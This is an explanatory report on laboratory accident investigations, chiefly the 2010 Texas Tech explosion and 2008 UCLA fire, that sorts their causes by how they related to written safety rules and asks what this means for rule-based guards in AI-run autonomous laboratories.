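# Laboratory accident investigations and the hazards autonomous science agents must anticipate

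## Laboratory accidents, their investigators and AI-run laboratories

A laboratory accident is an unplanned event in a place of research, teaching or testing that injures someone, damages property or releases something hazardous. For example, a flask explodes, a gas leaks, or a researcher catches the disease under study. After some of the worst accidents, investigators interview the people involved, examine the debris and paperwork, and publish an account of what happened and why. These accounts now also matter to engineers who are connecting AI systems to laboratory robots. Some of them hope to keep the robots safe with software that checks each action against written safety rules. How far that can work depends partly on how much of what went wrong in past accidents was covered by a written rule.

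### Small amounts, many procedures

A refinery or chemical plant makes a limited number of products within well-defined operating limits, so its engineers can study one process for years and write rules to fit it. Research laboratories work differently, and so does the US law that covers them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, regulates them under *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*, usually known as the Laboratory Standard. The standard defines a laboratory as a workplace that uses relatively small quantities of hazardous chemicals on a non-production basis. "Laboratory scale" means that one person can easily and safely handle the containers.

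The small amounts of chemicals used in laboratories limit the damage from accidents, but a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers in 2010 when a few grams of one compound exploded. The variety of chemicals and procedures is a harder problem. Federal investigators explained in the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* that laboratory workers handle more kinds of chemicals than factory workers do, and change both chemicals and procedures often. Even two students under the same professor may face quite different hazards. Texas Tech had 368 laboratories at the time, 118 of them in chemistry, and the investigators thought it unlikely that a university's central safety staff could fully understand the particular hazards of every one.

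Industry addresses this sort of problem with hazard analysis, an organised search for the ways an activity could cause harm, made before it starts. Chemical companies had practised it for more than 30 years by the time of the Texas Tech report, and one of their standard handbooks described 12 methods in 550 pages. The investigators found no comparable guidance for research laboratories, and they doubted that the industrial methods would transfer without modification, because those methods suit a process that doesn't change. The American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, has since published guidance for laboratories.

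### Who investigates, and how rarely

Many of the fullest public accounts of chemical accidents in the United States come from the Chemical Safety Board, a small independent agency. Congress authorised it in 1990 and it began work in 1998, according to its *Budget Request FY 2027*. Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC* summarises its remit as chemical accidents that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The agency investigates and makes recommendations but cannot punish anyone. It issues no citations, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026).

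OSHA issues citations, so its inspectors look for breaches of particular regulations. But federal OSHA has no authority over state university employees, and Texas had passed no law of its own to cover them, so Texas Tech followed the Laboratory Standard voluntarily. Some universities commission outside panels to investigate, as the University of Hawaii did after an explosion in 2016. Public-health and agricultural authorities usually investigate infections and escaped organisms. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly oversee the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

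A full Chemical Safety Board report starts with the days and minutes before the accident, then examines the wider circumstances. At Texas Tech, the investigators established what each person knew about the limits on quantity, compared the university's written safety plan with the federal standard, reviewed earlier incidents in the same research groups, and looked at what the agency funding the research had required, before making recommendations. They had to rely mostly on interviews because the laboratory notebooks were undated and did not always give amounts. Such interviews are a weak form of evidence because people who have been through an explosion are reconstructing choices that may have seemed trivial at the time.

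Most accidents are never investigated this way, partly because many fall below the reporting threshold. Employers must report a work-related death, in-patient hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye to OSHA, but not a small fire that somebody puts out with an extinguisher. The Chemical Safety Board is also short of staff. Its chair said at a December 2025 meeting that it had fewer than 50 people, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’*, and they also cover refineries, steelworks and chemical plants. When the agency took up the Texas Tech case, it said in *CSB to Investigate Laboratory Explosion at Texas Tech University Chemistry Department* (2010) that it saw serious accidents in high school and university laboratories every year. Yet its *Laboratory Safety* page lists only one investigation of a university laboratory,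 the Texas Tech case, alongside a bulletin on classroom demonstrations with flammable chemicals.

Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are even more likely to go unreported. The Texas Tech research groups had already had a near miss involving too large a batch, and nobody reported it outside the groups. There are no reliable figures on how often laboratory accidents happen.

So the investigated accidents are more severe than most, and fires, explosions and deaths are overrepresented. This bias may get worse as fewer people work in laboratories. If a reaction bursts its vessel in an unstaffed robotic laboratory, nobody is injured, and unless it wrecks the building, the accident may not meet any threshold for an outside investigation.

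The Chemical Safety Board's future is also in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) gives the board's budget for fiscal year 2026 as $14.0 million. For fiscal 2027, the President requested no funding, while the House Appropriations Committee reported a bill that would keep the $14.0 million. The agency is now operating under a stopgap law, signed on 2 September, that funds federal agencies only through 11 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). By January, Congress had turned down five requests from President Trump's White House to eliminate the agency, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026).

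The Chemical Safety Board's vacant seats may be a bigger worry than its funding. The agency should have five board members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. It has only two, and both their terms end in February 2027, Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* (2026) reported. The two must agree before anything passes. If only one remained, that member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation, according to an inspector general's findings relayed by AIHA (2026), an association of occupational hygienists. The board is still working for now, and in August 2026 it published its final report on a fatal explosion at a steel company's coke works, followed by a new safety video in November.

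### Layers of written rules

Investigators of a laboratory accident usually find several sets of written rules that applied, or should have. The law ranks highest, followed by the institution's chemical hygiene plan, a written programme of procedures, equipment and work practices for protecting people from hazardous chemicals. The laboratory's standard operating procedures (SOPs) rank below the plan and give step-by-step instructions for single tasks. Suppliers and manufacturers add safety data sheets for the chemicals and manuals for the equipment. "Written rule" here means a requirement in any of these, or in a checklist, that applied to the work.

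One binder can hold the layers. A template from the University of Kentucky (2025) has each laboratory fill in its own policies, protective equipment assessment, high-risk procedures and SOPs. It also has sections for the chemical inventory, the safety data sheets and the text of the Laboratory Standard.

That standard dates from 1990. Until then, OSHA had controlled hazardous chemicals with rules for individual substances and numerical exposure limits, which suited factories where workers handled large quantities of the same substances every day. For laboratories, it wrote what regulators call a performance-oriented standard, which sets the required result and lets the employer choose the means. The employer must have a written chemical hygiene plan and review it at least once a year. The plan must include SOPs "relevant to safety and health considerations", criteria for choosing control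 measures, steps to keep fume hoods working, training, and a named person in charge. It must also state which operations need prior approval, but the standard lists none and leaves the choice to each employer.

This was a sensible response to work that keeps changing, and it is hard to see how a federal agency could have written the procedures itself. The drawback is that the rules depend on who writes them. Two laboratories can both comply with the law even if one strictly limits batch size and the other has no rule about it.

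If a laboratory makes a new chemical for its own use and knows its composition, the employer must work out whether it is hazardous. If the chemical is a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume it is hazardous. That assumption is a good default, but nobody can use it to predict how the substance will behave when scraped, heated or dried.

The Laboratory Standard also doesn't require anyone to evaluate what it calls physical hazards before an experiment, which is a large omission. These hazards include explosives, flammable liquids and compressed gases, and the standard mentions them only in the training that employers must give. It defines a hazardous chemical by its danger to health, a definition that covers poisons, carcinogens, skin corrosives and asphyxiants. The Chemical Safety Board recounted that OSHA knew the plan would not cover every laboratory hazard and expected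 training and its other safety regulations to deal with the rest.

An appendix to the standard gives non-binding advice summarised from *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory*, a handbook from the US National Research Council. The Texas Tech investigators complained that OSHA had never updated the appendix to the 2011 edition, and OSHA did so in a notice in the Federal Register (2013). OSHA also stated in the notice that the recommendations do not modify any requirement of the standard, so a laboratory can ignore the handbook and still be within the law.

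### Aligned failures

The usual model of how accidents get through several layers of protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a defence, such as a regulation, a supervisor's review, a training course or a pair of goggles, and each has holes. If a failure passes through one slice, the next usually stops it, but an accident happens when the holes line up. The Chemical Safety Board applied this model in its Texas Tech investigation and found deficiencies in every layer of safety management inside the university, and gaps outside it in the regulations, the available guidance and the funding agency's conditions.

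In this picture, a causal factor is any condition or act that, according to the investigators, helped cause the accident or made it worse, however far it was from the bench. Someone who looks only at the last slice sees a student without goggles and concludes that students should be told to wear them. The investigators argued that fixes of this kind tend to prevent only the identical accident, while fixes higher up prevent many others.

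The investigators noted that the model leaves out how much each hole mattered and how reliable each layer was to begin with, so a count of holes does not measure blame. Two of the layers were also not independent. Texas Tech had modelled its chemical hygiene plan on the Laboratory Standard and carried over the standard's focus on health hazards, so both had the same hole where explosives should have been covered. Anyone who builds a further layer from existing written rules, in software or on paper, risks copying that hole again.

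### What an AI-run laboratory does in 2026

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) traces the idea from the 1970s and 1980s, when chemists let simple optimisation routines adjust reaction conditions in a closed loop, through a generation of purpose-built robotic platforms. Since 2022 developers have added large language models, which let scientists state requests in ordinary words. An autonomous laboratory agent is an AI system of this kind that plans experiments and operates the equipment with little human direction.

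*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the work as a cycle. The software keeps a record of what is known, selects the next experiment, translates that choice into a protocol the machines can execute, and runs it. It then collects and analyses the data, updates its record and starts again. For the translation step, language models in Coscientist, a well-known system, look up the equipment's documentation and write code that drives it. Language models in other systems, according to *Labference* (2026), coordinate mobile robots that carry samples between instruments, or give a robot arm target images to work towards. Unlike an error in a chat window, a wrong command at this step can break equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

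The University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory jointly run the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, to search for new materials. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night there. Robots move powders in small crucibles through mixing, furnaces and X-ray analysis, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. The laboratory iterates about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If the robots cannot reset it, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. People also refine the machines, set the direction of research and check the claims. The checking matters because the A-Lab's 2023 paper reporting dozens of new materials needed a correction after outside researchers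 questioned whether the materials were new.

The system sends e-mail alerts only about problems it can detect. It does not detect a slow change in a bottle's contents, and nobody is nearby to notice the smell.

Other groups restrict the agent more. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent order measurements, interpret the spectra, flag failed experiments and rank a set of oxidants, all within limits people had set for the campaign. Any operation that would change the physical state of the laboratory first had to pass authorisation and validation. The agent's ranking matched the one from a conventional script, and organic chemists confirmed its readings of the spectra. This is good evidence that an agent can do the analytical work, but weaker evidence of how it would behave with unrestricted control of the equipment, which the design did not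 allow.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Building Labs* that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures engineers built them for, and that each new kind of experiment takes extensive manual engineering. A person therefore goes over the set-up whenever the work changes, which has probably helped with safety. Bai and colleagues want to remove the need for this manual work. Their system designs, configures and operates its own set-up from a high-level goal, and they tested it on a real synthesis of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. If such systems spread, procedures in robotic laboratories will change all the time, which is what made human laboratories hard to write rules for, and people will have fewer occasions to review the changes.

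One proposed protection is the rule-based guard, software that checks each action an agent proposes against a list of rules, then allows, changes or blocks it. *LabGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a way to turn plain-language safety rules, manuals and SOPs into checks that run at the robot's controller.

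## Sorting the causes of an accident: the Texas Tech explosion as a worked case

The Texas Tech explosion had many causes, and a rule written in advance could have dealt with only some of them. To work out which ones, here and in later accidents, this report labels each cause by how it related to the written rules. Safety researchers already have several schemes for classifying causes, but they built them for other purposes, so this report uses its own.

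### The sorting questions

The method puts the same questions to each causal factor, in this order:

1. Did a written rule that applied to the work name this hazard? If so, the label is *rule broken* or *rule followed*, depending on what people did.
2. If no written rule named the hazard, could someone easily have written one? If so, the label is *missing rule*. If people were relying on know-how that they had not put into words, or could not, the label is *tacit knowledge*.
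3. Did someone change a procedure, a quantity or the apparatus during the work, without review? Then the label is *improvisation*.
4. Had equipment, material or surroundings changed without anyone noticing? Then the label is *unnoticed state change*.

A factor may take two labels. For example, a researcher who doubles a batch on the spot has improvised, and if the laboratory had no written limit but could easily have set one, a rule was also missing.

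The words "name" and "easily" both need a strict reading. A general duty to work safely does not name a hazard, because nobody can check a particular action against it. A rule was easy to write only if, before the accident, somebody in the organisation knew the relevant fact or could have found it in guidance available to the organisation, and could have stated it as a requirement that a colleague could check. Without that condition, almost every accident would have a missing rule, since an investigator can always write one afterwards.

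*Rule broken* covers both people who ignore a limit and people who never saw the document that sets it, so it implies no blame. The difference matters a great deal in a disciplinary hearing, but much less when deciding whether software with access to the rule could have given a warning.

### What HFACS, AcciMap and STAMP count

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) set out the scheme usually called HFACS in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They developed it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents because they thought Reason's Swiss cheese model never defined its holes. An HFACS analyst counts human failures at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Unsafe acts divide into errors, which happen within the organisation's rules, and violations, which wilfully break them.

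That division only partly matches the one needed here. Shappell and Wiegmann classify both applying the wrong procedure and having no procedure to apply as decision errors, and they don't count unknowingly breaking a rule as a violation. In aviation these overlaps may do little harm, because explicit procedures cover almost every phase of a flight. In research laboratories, work without a written procedure is common, and grouping it with misapplied procedures hides whether a procedure existed, which is the distinction that matters most here.

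*Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) presents the AcciMap, a chart with six levels, from government at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst marks the decisions at each level that helped shape the accident and draws the links between them. Decisions go on the chart whether or not anyone broke a rule or made an error, and many will have been sensible from the decision-maker's position. The purpose is to find the people who could make the system safer. The Chemical Safety Board drew a modified AcciMap for the Texas Tech explosion, which helps explain why its report ranges from a student's goggles to the terms of a federal research agreement.

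STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, treats an accident as a failure of control. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a hierarchy in which legislators, managers, operators and software each impose constraints on the level below and need feedback on whether those constraints hold. The causes in a STAMP analysis include constraints that nobody imposed or enforced, missing feedback, and a controller's incorrect picture of the process. In one of Leveson's examples, a computer-run chemical reactor, the software needed a constraint requiring it to always open the cooling-water valve before the catalyst valve.

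Leveson's missing constraint resembles a missing rule, and her wrong picture of the process resembles an unnoticed state change. But constraints can also be physical, such as the rubber seal that, in her account of the Challenger disaster, should have held back hot gas. Adding a sentence to a manual may not be able to supply a missing constraint of that kind.

The choice of scheme changes the results. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, applied all three to one accident, in which six students and their teacher drowned on a guided gorge walk, and got significantly different outputs. The schemes may also share a bias. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of studies that used such methods, found more contributing factors at the lower levels, among equipment, staff and operating processes. Perhaps more causes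 lie there, or accident reports may describe the workplace in more detail than the ministry.

### The ten-gram batch

On 7 January 2010, an explosive powder detonated while a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech was stirring it in a mortar. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. His job was to make and test new compounds for a programme, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, for detecting explosives that might become a security threat. He had joined the project about a year earlier with no experience of explosives. Nobody gave him formal training in them, so he prepared by reading the literature on his own.

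The two professors in charge had limited the amount anyone could make to 100 milligrams. They told some of the students and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones. None of the students the Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should work with "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. In December 2009 the student and a first-year student he was mentoring began making one compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams, so at least some batches exceeded the limit.

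To characterise the compound, the students had to heat samples and drop weights on them, which used up material. One heating test took about 20 milligrams. The drop test took 15 to 20 milligrams per drop and needed several drops from various heights. The students worried that small batches would differ from one another, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams, 100 times the professors' limit. They didn't consult the professors, and no written policy in the laboratory, the department or the university required them to. Nobody weighed the product, so the true amount is unknown.

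The students had found that small samples of the compound did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a common solvent, and they assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way. The batch came out clumpy, and the older student wanted even particles. Wearing goggles, he moved about half of it to a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. When he finished, he took the goggles off and walked away. Then he came back to stir the powder "one more time" without putting them back on.

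The same research groups had two near misses about three years earlier. In one, a student's reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. A fellow student suggested taking it out of its ice bath, the banging got worse, and the first student fled in fright. People concluded that a student should stay at the scene to brief the emergency services. The board thought they had missed several other lessons, such as that nobody had assessed the reaction beforehand and that no policy prompted the student to ask a professor instead of a peer.

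In the other near miss, a student mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The professor learned this at a group meeting after asking how much the student had made, and immediately divided the material into smaller, less dangerous portions. The student who was later injured saw this happen.

### Labelling the factors

The table applies the sorting questions to the main factors. Its middle column gives the evidence from before the accident, which is needed to judge whether a rule would have been easy to write.

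| Causal factor | What people knew or had in writing beforehand | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Students did not know of the 100 mg limit | The professors had told some students | Missing rule |
| Two students made about 10 g without asking | A professor had split up the earlier 30 g batch, but no document required students to ask | Improvisation; missing rule |
| The students trusted wetting to make a large amount safe | Their own trials with small samples | Tacit knowledge |
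| The student broke up the clumps by hand | The laboratory had no written procedure for the compound | Improvisation |
| He stirred the powder without goggles | He had worn them earlier in the same task; the group treated goggles as a personal choice | Missing rule |
| He had no formal training with explosives | A university SOP on explosives covered training | Rule broken |
| People learned little from the near misses | Both were known within the groups, but the university had no formal system for recording them | Missing rule |
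| The chemical hygiene plan did not cover explosions | The same plan required written procedures for carcinogens | Missing rule |
| The research agreement had no specific safety terms for explosives | It required prior approval for work with human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA | Missing rule |

Six of the nine factors involve a missing rule, and in most of those cases the organisation already had something close to it. The professors knew that larger quantities were more dangerous and had chosen a limit. The university's hygiene plan already required written procedures, hazard assessment and prior approval of some work, but only for health hazards. The funding agreement had a system for approving risky research in advance, but nobody had extended it to explosives.

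The board estimated that formal written warnings about scaling up, repeated to each new student, might have made the accident less likely. That seems about right. The injured student had watched a professor react to an oversized batch and still went ahead with one of his own, so a written limit might not have stopped him either. It would at least have given the first-year student a rule to cite.

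The broken rule is easy to miss. Texas Tech had an SOP called "Handling and Storing Explosives", and in an October 2011 webinar the Chemical Safety Board showed a diagram of causes that included "Internal explosives policy not followed". The board did not specify which provision the laboratory had broken. The SOP covered training and keeping records of the material used, and the student had received no formal training, so the training provision is the most likely candidate. Following the SOP fully might have taught him more about explosives in general, but it would not have given him a batch limit, because the SOP had none.

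The lack of a rule requiring goggles counts as a causal factor because the injury to his eye made the accident worse and the rule would have been easy to write, even though goggles would not have saved his fingers. But people in the laboratory were used to deciding for themselves. Several told the board that they chose eye protection according to how dangerous a task seemed, and some relied on ordinary prescription glasses. The professors made similar choices. This practice works badly when people misjudge the danger.

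No factor in the table has the label *rule followed* or *unnoticed state change*. These categories matter more in other accidents.

### Where two coders would disagree

Morshidi, Petihie and Norazahar (2018), in *Analyzing Human Factors Contributing to the Explosion in Texas Tech University Laboratory*, report that the professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, and they class the failure to consult the professors as a decision error. Under the definitions here, the limit is not a written rule, because nobody had written it down. It isn't tacit knowledge either, because the professors had put it into words and could easily have written it down. A second coder could still fairly call the students' larger batches a broken rule, since they exceeded the professors' limit.

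The belief about wetting is the hardest factor to classify. Tacit knowledge normally means know-how that works, but the students' unwritten belief held for small samples and failed at a larger scale. A coder might prefer *missing rule*, because the laboratory could have required a formal evaluation before anyone relied on wetting for a bigger batch. But it could not have written a rule stating the result in 2010, because nobody there seems to have known what such an evaluation would show.

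A state change that the board did not discuss may also have contributed. Hexane evaporates quickly, and the student left the mortar for a time before he came back to it, so the powder may have been drier on the last stir than he supposed. If so, the factor deserves a second label, *unnoticed state change*, and the accident looks less like overconfidence about quantity and more like a protection that disappeared unnoticed. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether this happened.

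The inspection findings are also hard to classify. University inspectors and the department's safety adviser often found violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the professor and the department chair, but in many cases nobody fixed them. The inspectors had no authority to close a laboratory, and their office reported to a vice president who had no authority over the professors. One coder would record these violations as rules broken, while another would leave them out, as the table does, because the board did not connect any particular violation to the explosion.

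Established schemes don't remove these difficulties. Morshidi and colleagues used HFACS and listed the lack of training as a skill-based error by the student. Shappell and Wiegmann reserve that category for slips of attention, memory and technique in well-practised actions. They classify a failure to provide training as a supervisory failure, and Morshidi and colleagues listed the lack of training there too. Morshidi and colleagues found no information for the HFACS category covering supervisors who fail to correct known problems, even though the board's report describes repeated violations that went uncorrected. These look like plain miscodings, but they appeared in a journal, and anyone who added up published HFACS results would include them in the totals.

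A larger experiment shows roughly how much trained people differ. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners analysed the 2018 collision in which an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then analysed it again four weeks later. They used AcciMap, a newer method called AcciNet, and CAST, the procedure for applying STAMP to accidents. The researchers supplied the list of contributing factors, so participants only had to place each one and then link or classify them.

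The main measure was the hit rate, the share of choices in one analysis that also appeared in the other. The researchers regarded anything above 0.8 as acceptable. When participants repeated their own analyses, the average hit rate was between 0.54 and 0.56 for each method. Comparisons between ten of the more experienced participants gave a median of 0.57 for CAST and 0.42 for the other two methods. Agreement was lowest on the links between factors in an AcciMap, at 0.27.

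Most of the participants were new to the methods and had only an hour for each analysis, so practised analysts might do better. But real investigators must also decide what the factors are, which the experiment supplied to its participants. Nobody has run a comparable test on the labels in the table above. Two coders would probably agree about the missing limit and the missing goggles rule but disagree about the wetting, so small differences between counts made with this method mean little.

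The count also depends on how investigators divide up an accident. Leveson illustrates this with an airliner that turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, after a pilot entered a single letter for a radio beacon instead of its full name. She lists seven explanations of how the pilot's intention led to the wrong entry, including pilot error, poor training, a confusing computer and the lack of an international standard. Each fully accounts for what happened. At Texas Tech, the unwritten limit, the gap in the hygiene plan and the gap in the funding agreement are to some extent the same omission at three levels, so the six missing rules are not six independent pieces of evidence.

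### Hindsight and the rule that looks obvious

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to see it as more predictable than it was. Dekker remarks in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators can safely assume they know more about an accident than the people caught up in it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists hindsight bias among the common traps for investigators.

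The 10-gram batch looks more reckless in hindsight than it would have to the students at the time. They had made the compound for about a month without an explosion, and their wet samples had not exploded in any impact. They also had a good scientific reason for wanting a single batch. The earlier near miss was ambiguous. A student who watched a professor hurriedly divide 30 grams of explosive might have learned that large batches are dangerous, or that people get away with them. The board itself asked in its webinar whether luck or some other protection had kept those 30 grams from detonating.

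Many rules that look obvious now would have been hard to pick out in 2009 from thousands of equally plausible rules about things that never went wrong, which is why the test requires evidence from before the accident. A quantity limit passes easily because the professors had already stated one, but a rule that hexane does not make 5 grams of this powder safe fails.

Experts disagreed about what the quantity limit should be. After the explosion, all the universities in the programme stopped their work with explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. A safety review board for the programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams. According to the US Navy guidelines it followed, this amount could injure a person but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors thought that risk was too high and set their own limit at 50 milligrams, half their old spoken limit.

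Any of the three limits would have ruled out the 10-gram batch, so disagreement about the number doesn't weaken the case that a written limit was missing. The disagreement does matter for ordinary work, because the students' usual 200 to 300 milligrams would be acceptable under the review board's limit and forbidden under the professors' new one. Whoever writes the rule also has to anticipate the gap left by a limit on each synthesis. Ten permitted batches of 500 milligrams, combined in one mortar for uniformity, come to 5 grams, which is about the amount that exploded.

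Texas Tech did revise its hygiene plan, and the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* records the board's recommendation on the plan as closed after acceptable action. The university updated the plan again in April 2015. In March 2016, a glass vial exploded in a chemistry laboratory there while an undergraduate was collecting a dry powder from it with a metal spatula. This time everyone present was wearing goggles, gloves and a laboratory coat, and the student was not working alone. The injuries were superficial, and the student returned to class the next day. The precautions may well have helped, but it is hard to know how much they did because the available account doesn't give the amount of powder.

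According to Texas Tech University's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* (2016), the researchers omitted a step when they recreated a published synthesis, and an unexpected explosive salt formed. A batch limit for known explosives would not have helped, because nobody thought they were making an explosive. The best label is *unnoticed state change*. A coder might add *rule broken* for the omitted step, but only if the published procedure had warned of the salt, because otherwise it was not a rule about that hazard.

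The university concluded that the researchers should have recognised the intermediate product as explosive from the reactions they were running. That may be correct, and a specialist might have foreseen it, but the university made this judgement after the vial had exploded. It advised researchers to look for possible explosive by-products before starting any synthesis and to treat them as explosive until proven otherwise. This advice only helps if somebody realises that such a by-product could form.

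## Safety knowledge that was never written down or never read

Chemists learn much of what they know about dangerous materials by watching other people. Some of this knowledge is tacit, and no rule could have captured it. In other cases, anyone in the group could have written it down, or a manufacturer already had and nobody read it. A fatal fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2008 shows how much it matters to distinguish these cases after an accident.

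### Polanyi's cyclist and Collins's lasers

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He had used cycling as an example in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to topple steers towards the fall, and for a given angle of imbalance the sharpness of the turn should vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it doesn't help anyone to ride. So a correct written rule can be useless to the person who needs the skill.

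The sociologist Harry Collins studied the same problem among physicists, interviewing British groups in the early 1970s that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser from a Canadian defence laboratory. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no group had built a working laser from published articles alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one, though contact didn't guarantee success. Part of the explanation, found later, was that one electrical lead had to be short, and the early builders did not know that its length mattered. People who copied the layout of a working laser got a short lead by accident, while others wired the same circuit with a longer lead and failed.

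Once somebody understood the problem with the lead, one sentence was enough to explain it. Collins later separated this sort of knowledge from the cyclist's in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), using three categories:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be written down but happens not to be, because people keep secrets, assume that everyone knows, or don't realise that a detail matters.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balance. Collins thought the obstacle here was the limits of human brains and muscles, so a machine might follow rules that a person cannot.
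- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, such as knowing how to cycle in the traffic of a particular city. Collins expected machines to find this the hardest, because people acquire it by living in the community.

Most relational knowledge, like the professors' unwritten quantity limit, counts as a missing rule under the sorting questions applied to Texas Tech. The term *tacit knowledge* is better kept for the other two kinds.

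### The UCLA fire

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate, was drawing tert-butyllithium, which catches fire in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out of the barrel. The liquid spilled on her hands and torso and ignited, setting fire to her synthetic sweatshirt. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died 18 days later.

The main public account is Baudendistel's *Investigation Report* (2009), written for California's workplace safety regulator. The regulator had already cited UCLA, which paid a fine of $31,875, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2012). Baudendistel's bureau then recommended charges of involuntary manslaughter, so his report argues for prosecution. The Daily Bruin (2012) noted that the regulator's earlier inquiry had not concluded that any violation was intentional. Prosecutors never brought the manslaughter charge,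 and a labour-code case against Sangji's supervisor, the chemistry professor Patrick Harran, ended in a 2014 agreement without a conviction. But the report quotes at length from interviews, many of them under oath, and the witnesses largely agree about how the group handled the liquid.

Sangji had a bachelor's degree and had been in the job for 11 weeks. At her previous employer, she had learned each new task by watching her supervisor do it, then doing it herself with the supervisor present. At UCLA she had carried out this reaction once, in October, and was now repeating it unsupervised at three times the scale.

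The manufacturer, Sigma-Aldrich, told users to read its bulletin on handling such liquids before they started. The bulletin recommended a needle one to two feet long, so that users would not have to tip the bottle. It also recommended using gas pressure to push the liquid into the syringe, because pulling the plunger tends to cause leaks and bubbles. Each syringe was normally to be used for only one transfer, since residues can jam it. Sangji's needle was about two inches long, so she had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side and could not clamp it properly, which left her one hand for the plunger. She was drawing about 53 millilitres into a 60-millilitre syringe, apparently for one of several transfers with the same syringe.

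Harran first told investigators that his group followed the bulletin. He later called it a general reference and said that people in his field pass such knowledge down the generations as "lore." He had not discussed the bulletin or the dangers of the liquid with Sangji. He assumed that an experienced postdoctoral researcher would show her the technique, but never checked whether the researcher had done so.

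The postdoc thought he had probably helped her but could not recall what he told her. When asked whether he had ever read the bulletin, he answered, "Honestly. Possibly not." Copies came with the bottles, and he put them aside because he was already confident in his technique, which he had learned at another university by watching and listening to colleagues.

### How much of this was skill?

The clearest example of a physical skill in the case is sensing how the plunger moves. Harran explained that its resistance changes with the solvent and the reagent, and that a stiff plunger needs two hands and a clamped bottle. The postdoc encountered a stiff plunger in roughly one in 20 transfers, and he pulled a little harder while trying not to pull it out. It would be difficult to write down exactly how much force to use.

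A sceptic would object that this skill is a distraction, and that most supposedly tacit factors are rules nobody bothered to write down. Calling them tacit can be an excuse for an organisation that never tried. The UCLA case supports much of this objection, because several precautions that make the work depend less on skill can each be written in a sentence. If gas pressure fills the syringe, nobody needs to judge how hard to pull. If the needle is long enough, the bottle can stay upright in a clamp and both hands are free. If the syringe has twice the capacity needed, the plunger stays well inside the barrel.

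Writing the rules down, as the sceptic suggests, had already failed at UCLA. The manufacturer had written most of them and shipped them with the product, but UCLA had no way of making sure that the person at the bench had read them. The postdoc's experience made this worse, because it was his reason for not reading the bulletin.

The postdoc also had less experience than it seemed. He had drawn more than 10 millilitres of this type of reagent only five to ten times. He had pulled the plunger out of a syringe a few times, but probably never with a liquid that ignites in air, so nothing serious happened. Apprentices can pick up bad habits tacitly, just as they pick up expertise. Baudendistel found that Sangji used many of the postdoc's improper techniques, and took this as a sign that the postdoc had given her some guidance.

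The bulletin also relied on knowledge that it did not state. It did not forbid plastic syringes, but a Sigma-Aldrich chemist told Baudendistel that it ruled them out in effect, because it required users to dry their glassware in an oven and plastic can't be oven-dried. An expert might make this inference, but a new graduate might not. The syringe's packaging didn't warn against this use either. Plastic syringes are not designed to be filled under pressure, so using one made another of the bulletin's instructions unsafe to follow.

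Advice about syringe capacity was also unclear. Baudendistel attributed the rule that a syringe should hold twice the volume being transferred to both the manufacturer and the scientific literature. The passages he quotes from the bulletin don't contain the rule, and the company's chemist called it a rule of thumb. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, and another sentence in the bulletin would have made it explicit.

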